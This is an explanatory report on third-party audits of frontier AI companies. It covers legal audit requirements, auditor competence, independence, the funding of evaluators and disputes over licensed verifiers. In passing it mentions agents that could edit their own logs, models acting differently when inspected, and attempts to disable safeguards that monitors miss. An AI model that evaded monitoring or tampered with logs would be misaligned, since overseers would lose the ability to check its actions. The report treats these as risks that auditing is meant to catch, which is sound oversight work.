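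The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the standards for auditing financial statements. They can help an AI auditor plan the work, gather evidence and keep records, but they don't specify how many attacks a filter should stop.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". It gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. If these restrictions are too strict, the auditor won't have the working papers that a second auditor would need to check the conclusion.

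The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the company has "substantially complied", with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff responsible enough power
- the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed

The lead auditor must sign the audit report. According to Brundage and colleagues, making lead auditors sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not having the audit done at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

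The required audit covers only one section of the Act, which includes the frontier safety framework and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announces that its model can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor may have to decide whether that is misleading, which is hard without a biologist. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported them on time. A buyer should add that check to the contract.

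The EU's Code of Practice is more specific, but mainly about people who test models. Its safety and security chapter calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". Its examples of suitable backgrounds for evaluation teams include a doctorate or recognised publications related to the risk, experience designing a widely used test for it, and three years of work in a relevant field. The Code doesn't specify who verifies these qualifications, and they don't show whether someone can investigate how a company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code separately calls for companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, but leaves open who that should be and how they should do it.

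The Code lets a company go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint one. The company must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Illinois audit clause has no such exception.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know and how much time an audit should take. A certification body that meets it should be better at auditing AI companies' procedures than one that mostly inspects factories. But its auditors still assess the management system, so meeting the standard is poor evidence that they can tell a good dangerous-capability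 test from a bad one.

### Whether qualified auditors exist

While the Illinois bill was in committee in May 2026, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that lawmakers had looked into whether anyone could do the audits and found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms. CBS News reported both statements in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill passed the House 110–0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

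Didech's reply shows that there are auditors to hire, but TechNet's main complaint was that auditors have no standard to measure against. Without one, two excellent auditors could examine the same monitor, agree that it misses 12 percent of attempts to disable a safeguard, and disagree about whether that is good enough.

The objection is weaker against the Illinois audit than against expert audits in general, because the auditor mainly has to determine whether the company did what its own framework promised. If the framework requires a test before each release, it takes little judgement to decide whether a missing test is a failure to comply. The auditor needs more judgement when the framework is vague, or when deciding whether nine tests out of ten amount to substantial compliance. A company can reduce the number of subjective decisions by making precise promises.

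Other trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* answers that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop them. It may, but the same small group of people would have to write the standards and do the first audits.

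Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the Act describes "a profession that does not exist". Auditors need no licence, and no board can admit or discipline them. They don't consider this a flaw in the law, because they think professions form after somebody demands the work. Their examples are the Chicago laboratory that began testing electrical equipment in 1894, the grading of grain at the Chicago Board of Trade, and the American securities laws of the 1930s.

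In all these cases, a profession did form. New York City's bias audits are a less encouraging precedent, since the state comptroller criticised their enforcement. Grain is also easier to grade than an AI model, because a model can behave differently when it is being inspected and last year's test may no longer work on it.

The Act forbids evaluators from having financial interests in the companies they examine, but it doesn't forbid research relationships, so Malackowski and Malackowski go too far when they write that it does. A researcher who once published a paper with a company's staff isn't obviously disqualified, though a grant from the company for that research might be a problem.

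There are probably enough qualified people to do these audits, but few have been brought together into complete teams. Someone has to assemble the first teams, and a buyer can't rely on a licence to show that a team is good.

### How to tell whether auditors are competent

Certificates are the easiest evidence to check but, for now, the weakest, because there is no accepted licence for auditing a frontier AI company. They are most useful for the parts of an audit that resemble ordinary security or accounting work. For example, a security qualification can show that someone knows how to test a network.

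Past findings are better evidence. The buyer should ask for an earlier report, redacted if necessary, and look for a problem the client hadn't known about. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful for this because a reader can follow the argument and judge whether the criticisms make sense. But auditors will show their best work, and a list of findings doesn't include what they missed. The buyer should therefore also ask what later went wrong at companies the auditor had passed, and what the auditor changed afterwards. Much of the best work will be confidential, which puts a new firm with no public reports at a disadvantage even if its staff are excellent.

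Supervised work is a good way to bring in newcomers. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, and letting people without accreditation do limited technical tasks. A newcomer could repeat part of an experienced auditor's work without seeing the result. If their conclusions differ, the lead auditor should find out why before assuming the newcomer is wrong. The main weakness of supervision is that it passes on the supervisor's blind spots as well as their skills.

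The most direct evidence of an auditor's skill is how many planted faults they find. Ten faults are enough for a rough test. Suppose a strong auditor has a 70 percent chance of finding each fault and a weak one has a 40 percent chance. If the pass mark is six out of ten, the strong auditor passes about 85 percent of the time and the weak one about 17 percent. Raising the mark to seven cuts the weak auditor's chance of passing to about 5 percent, but the strong auditor then fails about a third of the time. A buyer with few candidates should probably use the lower mark and look closely at which faults each candidate missed, because a security tester who misses a biology fault may still be a good hire.

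The buyer can run a cheaper test based on part of Asare and Wright's experiment on fraud. Each candidate gets a short description of a real safeguard and writes an audit plan, and a few independent specialists compare the plans. A strong plan for auditing an agent monitor would include a way to find out which agents the monitor doesn't cover. Candidates should also say which parts of the work they can't do. Very few people can assess biology, network security and model behaviour alone, so a candidate who claims to is probably misjudging their own limits.

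### Staffing a four-month audit

Suppose a company claims that it monitors the AI agents its staff use, that its newest model can't give substantial help with a biological weapon, and that it follows its own release procedure. The buyer has budgeted 24 person-months for the audit. The table shows one reasonable way to divide them.

| Role | Person-months | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | 4 | Scope, coordination, challenging the specialists, report |
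| Records auditor | 3 | Complete lists, random samples, dates |
| Model evaluator | 4 | Re-running company tests and designing new ones |
| Machine-learning engineer | 4 | Model versions, monitor settings, logs |
| Two security testers, six weeks each | 3 | Attacks on a copy of the test environment; access to weights |
| Biologist who has tested language models | 1 | Test questions, danger threshold, reading the model's answers |
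| Safety engineer | 1 | Shared causes of failure; assumptions in the safety case |
| Organisational investigator | 2 | Interviews; the history of one release and several alerts |
| Reserve | 2 | Whatever turns up |

In the first month, the lead, the records auditor and the engineer list the company's models and every place where agents run. The biologist spends a week checking that the company's test measures the right skill before the evaluator re-runs it. The security testers do most of their work in the second month. The investigator also starts interviews then, but keeps some time for the third month, when the team will have better questions. The safety engineer joins once there is enough evidence to examine the company's argument. The team spends most of the last month on disputed findings and the report.

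The schedule needs to change when one specialist's finding affects another's work. Suppose the security testers discover in week seven that agents can edit some of their own logs. The records auditor has already sampled those logs, so that sample is no longer good evidence. The engineer has to find a copy that the agents couldn't reach, and the investigator should ask who knew about the problem. The lead auditor can use the reserve for this extra work. Without a reserve, the team would probably mention the problem in an appendix and not investigate it further.

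The company makes a major release about every 110 days, so it may well launch a new model during the audit. The contract should state whether the team will examine that model. If so, the team will have to drop other work.

In one month, a biologist can judge whether the company's test is sensible and examine some of the answers. Building a new test of whether the model helps people make a weapon would take more, closer to the dozen people Stein and colleagues imagine for a single threat. The report should make clear the difference between reviewing the company's test and building a new one.

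If the budget falls by half, the buyer should drop one of the three claims instead of reducing every role. Removing the biologist saves only one month and leaves nobody who can assess the claim about biological weapons. If the buyer drops that claim altogether, readers at least know that nobody checked it.

The example also gives a sense of how many auditors the industry needs. Audits of this size at six companies would take 144 person-months, or 12 people working all year if the companies spread them out. If all six wanted their audits in the same four months, perhaps because of a shared legal deadline, they would need 36 people. Booking early may therefore matter as much as the fee.

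## Keeping auditors independent: who selects, pays and checks them

A competent auditor can find a serious gap and still underreport it. The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, asks for changes to the report and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Even without a bribe, an auditor may call a monitoring system "an area for continued improvement" rather than "inadequate", because both phrases can seem fair at the time and the harsher one is more likely to lose the firm next year's contract.

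Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) the auditor's worry about unfavourable reports: "Is my business going to dry up?" Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators work in a rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power". Evaluators who refuse a company's money still face this pressure, because they need permission to see unreleased models and the company can withdraw it as easily as it can end a contract.

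### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of changing these arrangements comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, each audit team needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of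 about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
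- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

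Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the old rules, whose auditors didn't expect it. For fine particles from boilers, auditors had reported 93 percent of those plants as within the legal limit, and 73 percent as only just within it. The backchecks found 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as legal, while the backchecks found 56 percent. Auditors had therefore falsely reported about 29 in every 100 readings as legal, compared with about 5 in every 100 under the new rules.

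Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. With the same qualifications and equipment, they reported more pollution, and reported more honestly, under the new rules, which kept plants from choosing or paying their auditors. A buyer who tests an AI auditor's competence but lets the AI company hire and pay that auditor may therefore have dealt with only the smaller problem.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of it. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest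 penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate. Capping their readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were real.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An assigned auditor on a low fee will skip measurements, a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can take a side payment, and an auditor who expects checks may still want a reputation for leniency if plants do the hiring. Reported pollution jumped at the new-rule plants when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonuses helped by themselves, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

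Gujarat's regulator began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now makes the assignments so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence them, and the plants pay a fixed fee.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other sectors, and frontier AI differs from textile dyeing in important ways. A second team can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit. But two experts who examine the same AI monitor may honestly disagree about whether it is adequate, so it would be hard to tell from a backcheck whether an auditor had been dishonest or just had a different opinion. The pollution regulator could also punish plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. An honest report on an AI company would have less effect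 if nobody could act on it. But auditors are probably more tempted to shade their reports in AI, because a dishonest judgement is harder to catch than an invented number.

### What factory auditors report, and when

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour and locked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing firm, at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

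Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They reported 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before. More experienced teams reported more violations, though each further year of experience added less. Better-trained teams also reported more, about one extra violation for every seven courses the most highly trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no reliable difference. Teams that included a woman reported roughly 5 to 7 percent more violations than all-male teams.

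These effects are small. The payment effect looks much smaller than the change in Gujarat, though the two aren't directly comparable because one is a count of violations and the other a rate of false readings. The factory auditors also all worked for one firm with an international reputation to protect, and the brands were watching for fires and scandals at their suppliers, so that firm had more to lose than Gujarat's small audit firms.

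Short and colleagues didn't assign the auditors at random. They compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for later audits usually finding less, which rules out some other explanations. But a brand that pays for an audit may also ask for a tougher one. Nobody repeated the inspections, so a higher count could include trivial complaints as well as problems another team would have missed.

Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look where they looked last time and grow closer to the managers. That is a problem for frontier AI, where the higher AI Assurance Levels depend on auditors who stay for years and a newcomer could spend weeks learning how a company runs its agents. A sensible arrangement would be to replace part of the team each year and have the new members examine the evidence on their own before they read last year's report.

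### Comparing the remedies

The table lists what each remedy does about the pressure on an auditor.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers learn who paid and what the auditor couldn't see | The pressure itself |
| Limit on revenue from one client | The auditor can afford to lose any one client | Dependence on a small industry |
| Cooling-off period | The auditor can't move straight into a job with the client | Friendships, and jobs after the period ends |
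| Pooled funding | The fee doesn't come directly from the client | The client may still choose the auditor and control access |
| Assigned auditors | The company can't shop for leniency | A poor auditor may be hard to replace |
| Signed findings | One person answers for the conclusion | Cuts that the company makes afterwards |
| Inspection of auditors | Hiding a finding becomes risky | The inspectors need skill and independence too |

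Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and evaluators have already begun it. Several have adopted AEF-1, the standard SecureBio cited when it disclosed its shortened test of Astra. Its questions cover the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. Readers couldn't have learned about the lost time from the test results alone, but disclosing it didn't give SecureBio more time to test. Voluntary disclosure also depends on the parties choosing to mention awkward facts. When Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, neither company's press release addressed Accenture's other business with Anthropic, which is promoting Anthropic's AI tools to large firms, according to NPR.

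A limit on the share of revenue an auditor can earn from one client works better in industries with more clients. International ethics rules for accountants treat it as a warning sign when one listed client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees. An evaluator that earned all its revenue in equal shares from six frontier developers would get about 17 percent from each. To stay below 15 percent, it would need other work, perhaps testing AI for hospitals or banks, which could take its best people away from frontier models.

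Cooling-off periods also have a drawback. American law generally bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm in the past year. A similar rule would make sense for the lead auditor of an AI company. But applying it to every specialist might keep good people out of auditing, because the companies they would have to avoid are the main employers in their field.

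Pooled funding doesn't need much money. Six AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would cost $6 million a year, about a twelfth of what METR says it raised in commitments over six months in 2026. It is harder to give someone the authority to collect from all the companies, including unwilling ones, and to spend the money without the companies' approval. If the companies ran the fund themselves, they could still withhold money from an auditor they disliked.

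Assigned auditors would have the largest effect on opinion shopping. If only one of five qualified firms would approve a monitoring system, a company that chooses its own auditor can look for that firm, whereas a random draw would give it a 20 percent chance of a pass. The draw would have to exclude firms with a conflict of interest, such as one that had helped the company fix its models, and in so small a field this might leave two or three firms. The company should be able to object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as a link to a rival, and someone outside the company should decide whether the objection is fair.

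A signature also does little unless somebody might later check the work. An auditor gains from staying quiet about a gap if the business saved is worth more than the expected punishment. Let L be the profit that an honest report would cost the auditor on average, and q the chance that somebody catches the omission. Silence stops paying when:

penalty > L / q

Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future profit, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points. The expected loss, L, is then $500,000. If inspectors re-examine 20 percent of audits, as in Gujarat, and notice an omission half the time, the chance of detection, q, is 10 percent, so the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter the omission. A penalty that large would ruin a small evaluator, and losing the right to audit might do the same. If someone other than the client assigns the auditor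 and pays a fixed fee, L falls close to zero and a modest penalty is enough. Honest auditors don't make this calculation, but over the years the market will tend to keep firms that omit unfavourable findings, because they lose fewer clients.

In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress gave the job of inspecting the auditors of American public companies to a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, examines samples of their work, investigates them and can fine them or bar them from auditing. The companies still choose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted a rule forcing companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't adopt it. In 2013, they could find no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party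 auditors.

An equivalent body for frontier AI could repeat part of an audit, or plant faults and count how many the auditors report. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that recommends a contract under which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor mentions it. Planted faults have an advantage over backchecks here, because the inspectors already know the right answer and don't have to argue about judgement.

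In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues proposed a different kind of board, a permanent one that would develop and keep updating both audit standards and methods. They argued that publishing more standards could do harm, since the standards would conflict and soon go out of date. Such a board would help when two auditors agree on the facts but disagree on the pass mark, but it would need the power to inspect to catch an auditor who hid the facts. Its members would need the same protection as auditors, because a company that can't influence its own audit has a strong incentive to try to influence the standard.

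### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments should create a market in regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and companies would have to hire one. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies left alone will regulate themselves too gently. Private regulators competing for customers would have a reason to find better and cheaper ways of testing.

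Fathom, a policy nonprofit, introduced a related plan in June 2025. It calls the private bodies Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs). Developers could choose whether to take part, and those certified by an IVO would get partial protection from certain kinds of liability. The government could withdraw an IVO's licence if its clients failed to meet the standards. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, has argued that IVOs could "insulate the facts" about an AI system from political decisions about what to do with them.

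The central objection is Scholl's comparison with credit-rating agencies. The government had certified these agencies too, and before the 2008 crash banks paid them to grade packages of loans. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could go to a competitor, so an agency that insisted on strict ratings would have lost its share of a booming market. Leniency brought in business at once, while the penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten the firms' survival. With IVOs, the protection from liability would give a developer one more reason to prefer a lenient verifier. Scholl adds that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. With L at $500,000, as in the example above, a fine of that size would deter an auditor only if the chance of being caught were above 67 percent.

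Other evidence on credit ratings supports him. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Freedman accepts this danger but sees it as a reason for licensing. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI labs for revenue would have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers today's arrangement, in which a company can hire any auditor it likes and no regulator can disqualify that auditor, but a weaker one to Scholl, who doubts that the threat of losing a licence would come soon enough or often enough. Under Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator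 could also impose real penalties on a developer while keeping it as a customer, a power that Scholl notes is missing from Fathom's plan.

Random assignment would prevent shopping, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The second year in Gujarat suggests a way to avoid this. Plants couldn't choose their auditors, but the auditors still had a reason to do better work because the central fund paid them more for accuracy. Whoever assigned the IVOs could similarly give more work to those that found more planted faults, or whose findings held up when a second team checked them. The IVOs would then compete for the assigner's approval. This would require a measure of accuracy that both sides trust, which is much easier to get for pollution than for AI. It would also require a government agency competent enough to use that measure, although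 part of the appeal of IVOs was that the government would need less expertise.

### Laws and promises at the end of 2026

California has gone furthest toward licensed verifiers. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day of the signing, according to CNBC. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company preferred a federal requirement but that California could help set the rules in the meantime. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps toward using IVOs.

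A registry at least lets people see who is auditing and collects complaints in one place. How well California's verifiers can resist pressure from their clients will depend on who chooses them for each job and whether the state ever removes one. Illinois's audit clause forbids fees that depend on the result, but such a rule can't remove an auditor's incentive to please a client that might rehire it next year.

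In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). IVOs are one of its main provisions. Fathom helped draft the bill, and Lehane told one of its sponsors that OpenAI supported the IVO provision. The bill had not become law by October. AI companies would presumably be less supportive if someone else picked their verifier, though a large developer's support doesn't make a plan bad.

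The White House accord of September 29 is a one-page voluntary agreement that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because the wording allows either, a company could hire an evaluator to run biology tests on one model and claim to have complied, even if nobody had examined its security or its release decisions. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". CNBC reports that the companies' pledges to bring in evaluators left open how to fund them, what access they would have and how they would report.

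### Who pays the evaluators now

Evaluators currently get their money in different ways. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, an AI business. Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It wants pooled or government funding in the long run. Vals AI, a startup that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, gets money from investors. It announced $40 million of new funding in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

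METR relies on donations. By August, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reports. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies or their employees, with one exception that it discloses. Some companies give it access to their products without charging for all the computing power it uses. METR says that this access and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

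Donors are a better source of funding for auditors than clients are, because donors lose nothing when a report is harsh. But donors' opinions can also bias an auditor. An organisation funded by people who worry about AI, for example, might find it easier to raise money with alarming results than with dull ones. The usual protection is to have many donors and publish the methods, but publishing them is difficult when the company can redact the evidence.

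Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. In its November report on Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had offered a job to one of the report's co-authors during the project, and that the co-author declined. METR has since changed its policy so that anyone in that position would have to withdraw from the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledged in May that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, of METR's technical staff, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. None of this shows that anyone altered a finding. Because the field is small, a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand it, so a buyer should ask for a written list of ties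 and keep the people concerned away from the relevant audits.

METR also depends on the companies for access. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" in the November report. That may well be true, but Anthropic decided what evidence readers could see, and Mother Jones points out that this kind of access remains at the companies' discretion. Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares its evaluators, have a legal right to be in a bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

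### The October dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on the company's employees, who know where the problems are. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that in his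 exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and said their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In an October 9 statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and it generally keeps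 employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal's sources also said the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety group, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by thezvi, who sides with the researchers.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and the researchers say they haven't seen it. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. This suggests that the company tolerated some public criticism, but not necessarily frank conversations with METR. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It hasn't done so, and in November it announced agreements with four organisations, including METR.

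Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who read about the case might reasonably decide to tell an auditor as little as possible. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An auditor who interviewed those colleagues might hear only good news and could easily mistake their caution for a lack of problems.

An audit contract can reduce this risk. It should list the subjects employees may discuss with the auditor and treat those conversations as part of their work. It should also give the auditor a way to receive information without the company's knowledge. If the company dismisses or reassigns someone who has helped with the audit, it should have to tell the auditor promptly and let the auditor speak to that person. The company could still dismiss an employee who leaked secrets, but it would have to show the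 auditor its evidence. The auditor could then report whether the evidence was convincing, without publishing the details.
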